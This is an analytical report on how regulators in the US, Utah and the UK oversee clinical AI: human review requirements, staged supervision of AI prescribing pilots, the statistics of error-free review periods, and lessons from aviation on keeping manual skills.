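In August 2026, the FDA authorised a robot that draws blood autonomously, the first of its kind according to *FDA authorizes robotic blood draw device* (Weaver, 2026). That month the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes to judge risk on two scales. One is the clinical significance of the task. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) describes the other as autonomy, which runs from information that does not direct any action to fully autonomous action.

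The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that a device would first be tested against benchmarks outside the clinic, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. This addresses the difficulty of testing a language model, which may give thousands of different answers to questions that its maker never anticipated. IDx-DR was easier to test because it could give only two disease results, so one trial could measure how often each was right.

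Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would partly reverse the approach taken with IDx-DR, whose maker had to produce the evidence before sale. Monitoring could reveal rare errors that no trial would find, but those errors would affect some patients before the FDA learned of them.

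The paper is not settled policy or even draft guidance, and it does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. Comments closed on 19 October, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a more immediate step, a federal scheme that lets such devices reach patients first, with their safety to be proven later. If that account is right, the agency has already begun to accept the trade-off that its paper presents as an open question.

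### Why the FDA cannot order doctors to keep a skill

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices able to perform a doctor's duties. Their doubt arises from the 1997 practice-of-medicine provision, which the U.S. Court of Appeals summarised as one that "prohibits the FDA from regulating the practice of medicine" in a case about electrical stimulation devices. FDLI's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022) notes that the agency had acknowledged this limit.

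The FDA has one power that comes close to regulating skill. It can restrict a device to people with "specific training or experience in its use" if it finds this necessary for safety and effectiveness. For example, it might require endoscopists to complete a course before they use polyp-detection software. But it cannot exclude a doctor solely because she lacks certification from a recognised specialty board or the training to qualify for it.

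Requiring doctors to prove every year that they can still find polyps without the software would be much harder to justify. The power refers to training and experience in using the device, whereas this test would measure work done without it. An objecting doctor could also point out that the practice-of-medicine provision expressly preserves restrictions on a device's sale, distribution and labelling, but does not mention restrictions on its use.

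Even if the test survived a legal challenge, the FDA could enforce it only by taking the software away. An endoscopist who failed because she could no longer do colonoscopies well unaided would keep her state licence and could continue doing them without the software.

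## US state laws that require a clinician's decision, and Utah's pilots

Federal device law leaves medical practice to the states, so most American rules on what a clinician must do with an AI's output come from state law. Several states now require a licensed person to make certain decisions, whatever the software recommends. Utah has instead suspended some of its licensing rules so that companies can test AI prescribing under supervision that is gradually reduced.

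### Who may deny care in California

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called utilisation review. Many insurers use software to sort the requests. California's SB 1120 has governed that software since 1 January 2025. *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists requirements on decision-making, human oversight, disclosure and audits.

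Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Reed Smith (2024), another law firm, notes that software may not delay care on those grounds either. Software may still approve a request by itself. The distinction is sensible because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

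According to Mondaq's *California limits health plan use of AI in utilization management*, the law also requires a tool to use the patient's own clinical history and the circumstances that the requesting doctor describes. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups. For example, if software predicts that the average patient needs 14 days in a nursing home, an insurer cannot stop paying on day 15 for that reason alone. The person who makes the decision must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

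An insurer that breaks these rules risks an administrative penalty from the state's managed care director or insurance commissioner, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A wilful breach by a health plan is also a crime. But many large employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and federal law exempts their plans from state insurance rules.

### Denials in about a second

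California required a human decision before SB 1120. A State Assembly analysis of the bill lists, as existing law, the rule that a licensed and competent professional decides on medical necessity. An insurer can formally comply with such a rule without the professional really making the decision.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the test or procedure did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed this account, saying that the software used simple matching rather than AI, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it.

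At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take doctors 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Almost all of the time saved came from not reading the files, so insurers have a strong reason to keep human review as limited as the law allows.

SB 1120 would probably prohibit the practice as reported, because nobody can consider a patient's history and circumstances in 1.2 seconds. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's program would not have to count as AI, and it applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

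The wording is much less effective against a reviewer who takes a minute or two. If the software recommends a denial and summarises the file, a doctor who reads only the summary and agrees has arguably considered everything the law mentions. But she will not know if the summary left out a failed earlier treatment. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to record which documents the reviewer opened or report how often she rejects the software's recommendation. A regulator could ask for such records in an audit, and an override rate near zero across thousands of recommended denials would be a good reason to look further.

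An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* would have had a licensed physician supervise the insurer's use of the tool, and that physician could have looked for faults across many cases. The enacted law instead puts the main duty on the person deciding each case, though it also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically.

### Other states' wording

In 2025, Illinois went further than California by banning AI from providing therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, a licensed therapist may use AI for administrative help, but the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The ban on conversations is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to establish who talked to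 the client. The rule on treatment plans has the same weakness as California's, since a therapist can approve a plan she has barely read.

Texas's SB 1188, also from 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records it creates. The review must follow standards set by the Texas Medical Board, so the board could define a proper review without new legislation. But a doctor could confirm that an AI-written note matches what the patient said and still not reconsider the diagnosis in it.

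An Arizona law that took effect on 1 July 2026 comes closest to describing the thinking a clinician must do. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A director who signed a batch of denials without reading them would clearly break this rule, but the word "solely" leaves room for one who glances at the file and then follows the software.

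California also has a rule that encourages review but doesn't require it. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), clinics must tell patients when generative AI has written a message containing clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A clinic that wants to avoid the notice therefore has a reason to count a quick look as a review.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose legislation to override them. The order could not repeal a state law by itself. California's older requirement that a qualified person make the denial does not mention AI, so it might survive even if Congress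 or a court blocked the newer rules on software.

### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax particular rules for one company during a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, calls the pilot a significant departure from traditional state controls on medical practice.

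The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks the prescription against an electronic database and asks her whether the drug is working, what else she takes and whether she has had side effects or new illnesses. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, or refers her to a doctor if the case is complicated. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

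The AI may renew prescriptions for more than 170 drugs, from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision after the prescription goes out. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The company must report how often its AI and the physicians agree, but the agreement does not set a minimum rate that the AI must reach before supervision loosens. It also does not require a test of the reviewers, such as including a few renewals that they should reject.

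Under one clause of the agreement, Utah will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. So a doctor's name can appear on a prescription she did not decide to write. The clause at least makes the doctor's limited role clearer than a one-second sign-off would, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue.

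### The medical board's objections and the first results

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. Without this, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

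The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but did not define the term, and they invited the board to look at the data. The reply answers the objection only for the first phase, because the board's main concern was renewals without a physician's assessment, which the later phases allow.

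Much of the dispute is about what to compare the AI with. The board described what a careful doctor should do at each refill, while Doctronic wrote in its proposal that it believes clinicians now often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. A doctor who renews the drug from her inbox cannot measure it either. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office likewise compared access to patients' health records with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

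About three months after launch, the AI office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the AI and the physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports later figures, in which reviewing physicians agreed with the AI in 91 per cent of cases at first and in 97 per cent after a second review. Yesil warns that agreement does not prove safety. Automation bias may also have raised these rates if the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves, and the sandbox agreement does not require them to decide first.

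The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically bars AI from handling prescriptions. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, give some medical history and upload photos of their faces. The AI chooses a cream or gel and checks on the patient weekly. Nolla's clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working or the patient needs a different kind of treatment.

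A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient and check a weekly sample after that. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would end it near the 600th patient. He also said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests may well have removed many faults, but they cannot show how the AI handles patients who take bad photographs or leave out part of their history.

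Utah seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. Its AI office director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that members of the medical licensing board had helped develop this pilot. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes.

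Two other pilots announced that week cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

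On 24 November 2026, the AI office published draft legislation that would replace one-off agreements with general rules. The draft has three classes of AI system, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes the decision. A directive system follows a pre-approved protocol and may act before any provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose and treat patients, or prescribe drugs, with no "meaningful review" by a provider.

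Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed professional has assessed what the AI produced for that one patient, and has done so before the patient receives it. The draft also lists five things that do not count. This improves on laws that only name who must decide, because approving a batch of outputs unread would not qualify. The definition would also stop a company from calling Doctronic's later phases human review, since nobody looks at the prescription before it goes out. But a provider who looks at each output may still accept wrong ones, and a definition cannot measure how often that happens.

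The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for other states, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do. The institute compares its approach to the way nurse practitioners gained wider powers through supervised practice. But supervision is useful only if the supervisor can tighten it after bad results, and a supermajority requirement would make that harder.

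### What a run of error-free cases shows

Suppose physicians review *n* cases and find no serious errors. If the AI's true rate of serious error is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as compatible with the result unless this chance is below 5 per cent, so the highest compatible rate is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

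| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 61% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 0.2% |

An AI that makes a serious error for one patient in 200 would therefore probably get through Nolla's first stage without making one. Even 500 cases without a serious error are compatible with a rate of 0.6 per cent, or 600 serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions, though the true rate could be far lower.

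These limits assume that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limits double, to about 6 per cent after 100 cases and 1.2 per cent after 500. So a clean record depends on the reviewers' skill as well as the AI's. Some harm also takes months to appear, and Doctronic has to report only harm it learns of.

The calculation also treats all cases as alike. With more than 170 drugs on Doctronic's list, 250 patients average fewer than two per drug, and some drugs may not come up. A good record with allergy tablets is little evidence of safety with blood thinners. Dinsmore reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be considerably safer, but the signed agreement refers only to the first 250 patients. The proposal also provides for continual improvements to the AI, and after a substantial change, the earlier cases are weaker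 evidence about the new version.

A regulator should therefore decide what rate of serious error is tolerable before choosing how many cases to review. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, or about 250 hours of physicians' time at five minutes a case. That seems affordable for a company that hopes to serve a whole state. If reviewers find one serious error in 500 cases instead of none, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.6 to about 0.95 per cent, so the review period should be longer.

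The tolerable error rate should depend on how well doctors do the same task and how much harm an error can cause. A few hundred cases may be enough to move to reviewing renewals after the fact for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but they are not enough for a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal could lead to a stroke or a serious bleed.

Once physicians review only a sample, their chance of seeing an error depends more on the number of cases they review than on the percentage. Suppose an update makes the AI commit serious errors in 1 per cent of cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error within a month, physicians must review about 300 cases. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians reviewing a 10 per cent sample would see only 100 and have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no serious errors. At 100,000 renewals a month, a 0.3 per cent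 sample would be enough.

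## Staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

Utah grants its exceptions to one company at a time. The United Kingdom is considering a similar approach for the whole country, called staged authorisation, in which a new medical AI would first work under close supervision and gain more freedom as evidence of its safety accumulated. An expert commission published this proposal in September 2026 as one of 44 recommendations. The government accepted all 44 in October, but it has so far promised only to explore staged authorisation.

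### The National Commission and its evidence

On 26 September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, announced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye specialist in the National Health Service (NHS), and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The Commission could give advice but had no legal powers. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the first meeting describe it as an independent group hosted by the agency. This arrangement calls for some caution, because several of the Commission's recommendations would give the MHRA more power.

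According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's remit covered device law, clinical practice, accountability and how organisations govern their use of AI. It could therefore consider both a device and the clinicians who use it, which is difficult for the FDA.

The Commission took written evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. HTN's longer account, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, reports that 61 per cent considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient and 65 per cent wanted more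 done on post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a device after it goes on sale. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not show what British clinicians or patients in general think. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, concludes that the findings call for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, wrote in its submission that existing enforcement copes badly with software because regulators are used to tangible failures, such as a part that breaks. Software usually does harm less directly, through misleading outputs, bias, gradual drift or users who trust it too much. Over-trust is especially hard to detect because the software may be working as its maker promised.

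The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people in all, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling firm Ipsos also held workshops with 78 members of the public. Participants made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI in healthcare. These demands can conflict, because a doctor's review may make a highly accurate AI's results less accurate.

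### Learner plates for AI

When the MHRA announced the recommendations, it compared staged authorisation to L-plates. British learner drivers display these plates, marked with a red "L", on the car and must have a qualified driver beside them.

Suppose a company has built a model that reads chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. Under the Commission's recommendation, the MHRA would first allow it into use under "close supervision and tight guardrails". According to HTN, this could happen through partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with additional risk controls. For the X-ray model, the controls might restrict it to adult patients at four hospitals, where a radiologist would read every image before a report went out. The hospitals and the company would collect evidence of how safely and accurately it worked on real patients. If the evidence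 was good enough, the model would receive fuller authorisation. The MHRA would presumably make that decision, since the Commission addressed the recommendation to it.

Staged authorisation has advantages. No trial before sale can show how a model will behave in every hospital, and a regulator that insists on complete evidence first may keep a useful tool from patients for years. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June that his agency's methods assume a very long development time, which suits medicines but not AI. A model could be obsolete before a conventional assessment ended. But the first patients would be exposed to a less proven product, so the supervision has to be good.

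Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's account gives a number of cases, a maximum error rate or a minimum length for any stage. Utah's agreements at least specify how many patients the AI must treat before supervision is relaxed. Without a threshold set in advance, the MHRA would have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing each model's results, probably while the company and its partner hospitals were pressing for a favourable decision.

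The comparison with learner drivers suggests two further conditions. A learner's supervisor must be able to drive, and an independent examiner decides whether the learner passes. Similarly, the radiologists supervising the X-ray model would need to be able to read the images well without it. Someone with no stake in the partnership would also need to assess the results, because a hospital that has spent money and staff time on a model has a reason to hope it succeeds.

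Good results at well-prepared hospitals may also fail to carry over to others. Suppose the model makes a serious error in 4 per cent of cases. If radiologists at the first four hospitals catch three quarters of these errors, 1 per cent of patients are affected. If radiologists elsewhere have less time and catch only a quarter, the same model's errors affect 3 per cent. If the MHRA granted full authorisation based on the first figure, it would underestimate the harm at these other hospitals by a factor of three. It could reduce this risk by including some ordinary hospitals before it removes the limits.

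A maker might also avoid the learner stage by declaring its product class I, which generally exempts it from independent assessment, as in the EU. According to HTN, the Commission found that many makers of AI products do this. They would have little reason to accept close supervision instead. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight before use, and it wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a new classification system. Staged authorisation would do little for safety if the riskier products could still enter the market through self-registration.

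### Monitoring and penalties after authorisation

The Commission recommends that monitoring continue throughout a device's working life. Makers would report on performance more regularly, with a defined process for reporting any decline. The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians tell the MHRA about suspected side effects of medicines and problems with devices. The public could search for a product's safety information, including any adverse incidents.

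Yellow Cards depend on someone noticing a problem, which most participants in the Marburg experiment failed to do. Regular performance data would depend less on alert clinicians, so this recommendation is more promising than an improved reporting form. But data on the software alone would not show whether clinicians trusted it too much. If the X-ray model's error rate stayed the same while radiologists caught fewer of its errors, more patients would be harmed, but the maker's report would show no change.

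Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes a recommendation for a way to identify AI devices in use, including which version is running. Monitoring could easily fail without this. If an update raised a model's miss rate from 2 to 5 per cent, and a quarter of cases went through the new version, the combined rate would be only 2.75 per cent, which might look like ordinary variation. Separate figures for each version would make the fault much easier to see.

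Updates also complicate the learner stage. The Commission argues that current rules make it hard to keep models up to date, and wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance. A company would then not have to start again whenever it fixes a small fault. But a large enough update effectively produces a new model, and the old model's results from the learner stage are weak evidence of how the new one will perform. The MHRA will need to decide how large an update must be before a model returns to close supervision.

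The Commission recommends stronger enforcement, including fines, against manufacturers that break the law. ABHI's submission also calls for credible enforcement, especially for self-declared products, even though its members could be fined. Without such enforcement, a company that follows the rules bears costs that a careless competitor avoids.

### New duties for hospitals and clinicians

The Commission proposes to divide responsibility between makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. When a hospital buys an AI product, the contract should state which risk controls each side has promised. According to HTN, the Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

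Unclear responsibility was one of the National Commission's earliest concerns. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) quotes the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, where commissioners agreed that uncertainty about liability was "a significant blocker" to adoption. A good contract could help, for example by obliging the maker to warn of a newly discovered fault within two days and the hospital to give radiologists enough time to check the output. But a radiologist is not normally a party to that contract, so she may have no way to enforce it if the hospital gives her only 90 seconds per scan.

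NHS Resolution, which runs the schemes that cover NHS organisations against negligence claims, welcomed the report and published accompanying guidance on indemnity for AI. Such schemes can compensate a patient, but a doctor may still have to explain to her professional regulator why she accepted a wrong output. British doctors usually belong to a separate defence organisation that helps with such cases. Contracts between makers and hospitals leave this risk with the doctor, whom some critics of AI oversight call a "liability sink".

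The government's health departments would also develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for hospitals to assess whether they can use a product safely. Hospitals would describe their own risk controls and could consult those of others. This would cost little, and small hospitals would not have to work everything out alone. The toolbox would be a weak check on entry to staged authorisation, because a hospital that wants early access to a promising model has an incentive to rate itself as ready. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to introduce and monitor AI at the scale now needed.

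The recommendation most directly concerned with whether clinicians can catch errors is that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. The guidance would cover how to take human factors into account when developing, designing and testing AI devices. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety failures in England, welcomes the recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). For the X-ray model, this could mean watching radiologists use it at the end of a long shift and counting how many deliberately planted errors they catch. Such guidance would go further than the EU's AI Act, which does not require these tests. But because it would only be guidance, its value would depend on whether the MHRA expected to see the results.

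The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells healthcare professionals that the proposals could strengthen their training, give them better evidence about AI tools, support their professional judgement and clarify their responsibilities. The Royal College of Radiologists says it will contribute a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. Lectures, like the AI literacy that EU law calls for, will not preserve a radiologist's ability to read X-rays unaided.

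Neither the MHRA's announcement of the recommendations nor HTN's detailed account mentions clinicians becoming worse at unaided work, and neither does HSSIB's response. Stronger training could include unaided practice, and a readiness assessment could measure how well staff perform when the AI is off, but someone would have to add these requirements.

Imposing them on individual doctors would fall more naturally to the professional regulators than to the MHRA. The General Medical Council, for example, licenses the UK's doctors. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees these regulators, has been bringing them together to discuss AI (*PSA welcomes National AI Commission report*, 2026). The authority's chair, Caroline Corby, said that professionals need clarity about what is expected of them. A duty to maintain unaided skill would be one way to provide it.

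### AI scribes outside device law

Staged authorisation would not cover some of the AI that British clinicians use most widely, because the law does not treat it as a medical device. Ambient voice technology listens to a consultation and writes the notes. HTN reports that under recent MHRA guidance, such a product falls outside device law if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

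The clinician's review helps to keep the product outside device law, as it does under the American exemption for decision support. Device law therefore does nothing to ensure that the clinician reviews the output properly. The guidance instead advises users to consider what practices they need for safe deployment.

Robinson reports that one region of the NHS in England has agreed a deal to supply the company Heidi's voice technology to 1,239 general practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in hospitals and community services. If a summary leaves out a patient's remark about chest pain, the next doctor to read the notes will not know that she made it. HSSIB has begun investigating the use of this technology in hospitals, where it thinks adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications.

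### What the government has promised

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out first steps for each. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) and *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (Healthcare Today, 2026) describe the main commitments, some of which are much more definite than others.

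| Commitment | Responsible body | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ways to monitor AI devices after sale | MHRA | Applications opened in October 2026 | Third phase of the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox |
| New approach to devices that change over time | MHRA | By December 2026 | Draft guidance |
| Decide which AI products are devices and in which risk class | MHRA | Begins in 2027 | Consultation |
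| Plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations | Government | By spring 2027 | Roadmap |
| Staged authorisation | Government | None reported | To be explored |
| Better redress for patients after poor care | Government and health bodies | None reported | Commitment to work together |

None of the dated steps changes the law by itself. The sandbox will produce evidence for later policy, and the MHRA can use guidance to explain how it applies its existing powers, but not to create new ones. New fines, for example, would need a basis in legislation. The Commission also asked the MHRA to review the UK's medical device regulations and update them where necessary. Binding rules on classification would most naturally go in those regulations. Because the consultation starts only in 2027, such rules seem unlikely to apply before 2028.

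Beginning with monitoring is sensible in one respect, because the MHRA can find out what data hospitals can collect before it relies on such data to release models from supervision. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) confirms that this is the focus of the new Airlock phase. The MHRA could also use the phase to learn how often clinicians catch a device's errors, if it asked participating hospitals to record clinicians' judgements before they saw the AI's output. That would give it evidence for deciding how much supervision a learner model needs and which clinicians can provide it.

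## How aviation keeps pilots able to fly by hand

The European, American and British rules on medical AI do not require doctors to prove that they can still do their jobs without it. American airline pilots face a much closer equivalent, because they must fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator every two years, and captains must also pass a proficiency check every year. On passenger flights, though, the US regulator mostly just encourages pilots to practise hand flying.

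### The crash of Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States.

The plane was too high on its approach. The pilot at the controls selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the plane was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot started a climb instead. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. That switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, into a mode that did not control speed. Neither this pilot nor the two others watching noticed the change.

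At 500 feet the engines were still idling and the plane was descending far too quickly, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (AINonline, 2014). The NTSB also blamed fatigue and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automatic systems inadequately.

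The crash of Asiana Flight 214, often cited as a case of lost manual skill, was also a failure of monitoring. The autopilot was off, and the crew's main mistake was failing to notice that nothing was controlling the speed. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB found the pilots' certification and qualifications were not factors in the accident. A crew can therefore meet the formal requirements and still fail to monitor a machine. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB still urged Asiana to provide more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

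### Which skills airline pilots kept

One accident cannot show how well pilots in general keep their skills. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots flew parts of a route on autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and then by hand without it. They also had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Finally, the researchers made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. In this last test, the pilots were in a similar position to a doctor whose AI has started to go wrong without any alert.

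The pilots' ability to steer and scan the instruments held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. The arrival was the only phase they flew both by hand and on autopilot, and they did not make significantly more errors by hand. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The pilots had more trouble with partial automation. When climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while steering by hand with the display and autothrottle on, but only two of 32 with both off. Similar errors during the arrival led Casner and colleagues to suspect that pilots did not fully understand the autothrottle when they used it without the autopilot. The Asiana crew also did not fully understand the autothrottle in that situation.

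The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. None of them still practised navigating by beacons, and only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew so slowly that the stall warning went off.

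Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so they could not prove that automation had caused the weaknesses. But they describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills remained strong, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. The similar results make the pattern more believable, though the pilots in the older study had stopped flying altogether.

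Attention may matter as well as practice. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots might keep their skills by closely following what the automation does, or the inattentive pilots may always have been worse navigators.

If medical skills follow the same pattern, an endoscopist would still steer the camera well long after she had become worse at judging what it showed. Unaided practice would then need to be frequent and focus on judgement.

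### What pilots must do and what they are free to skip

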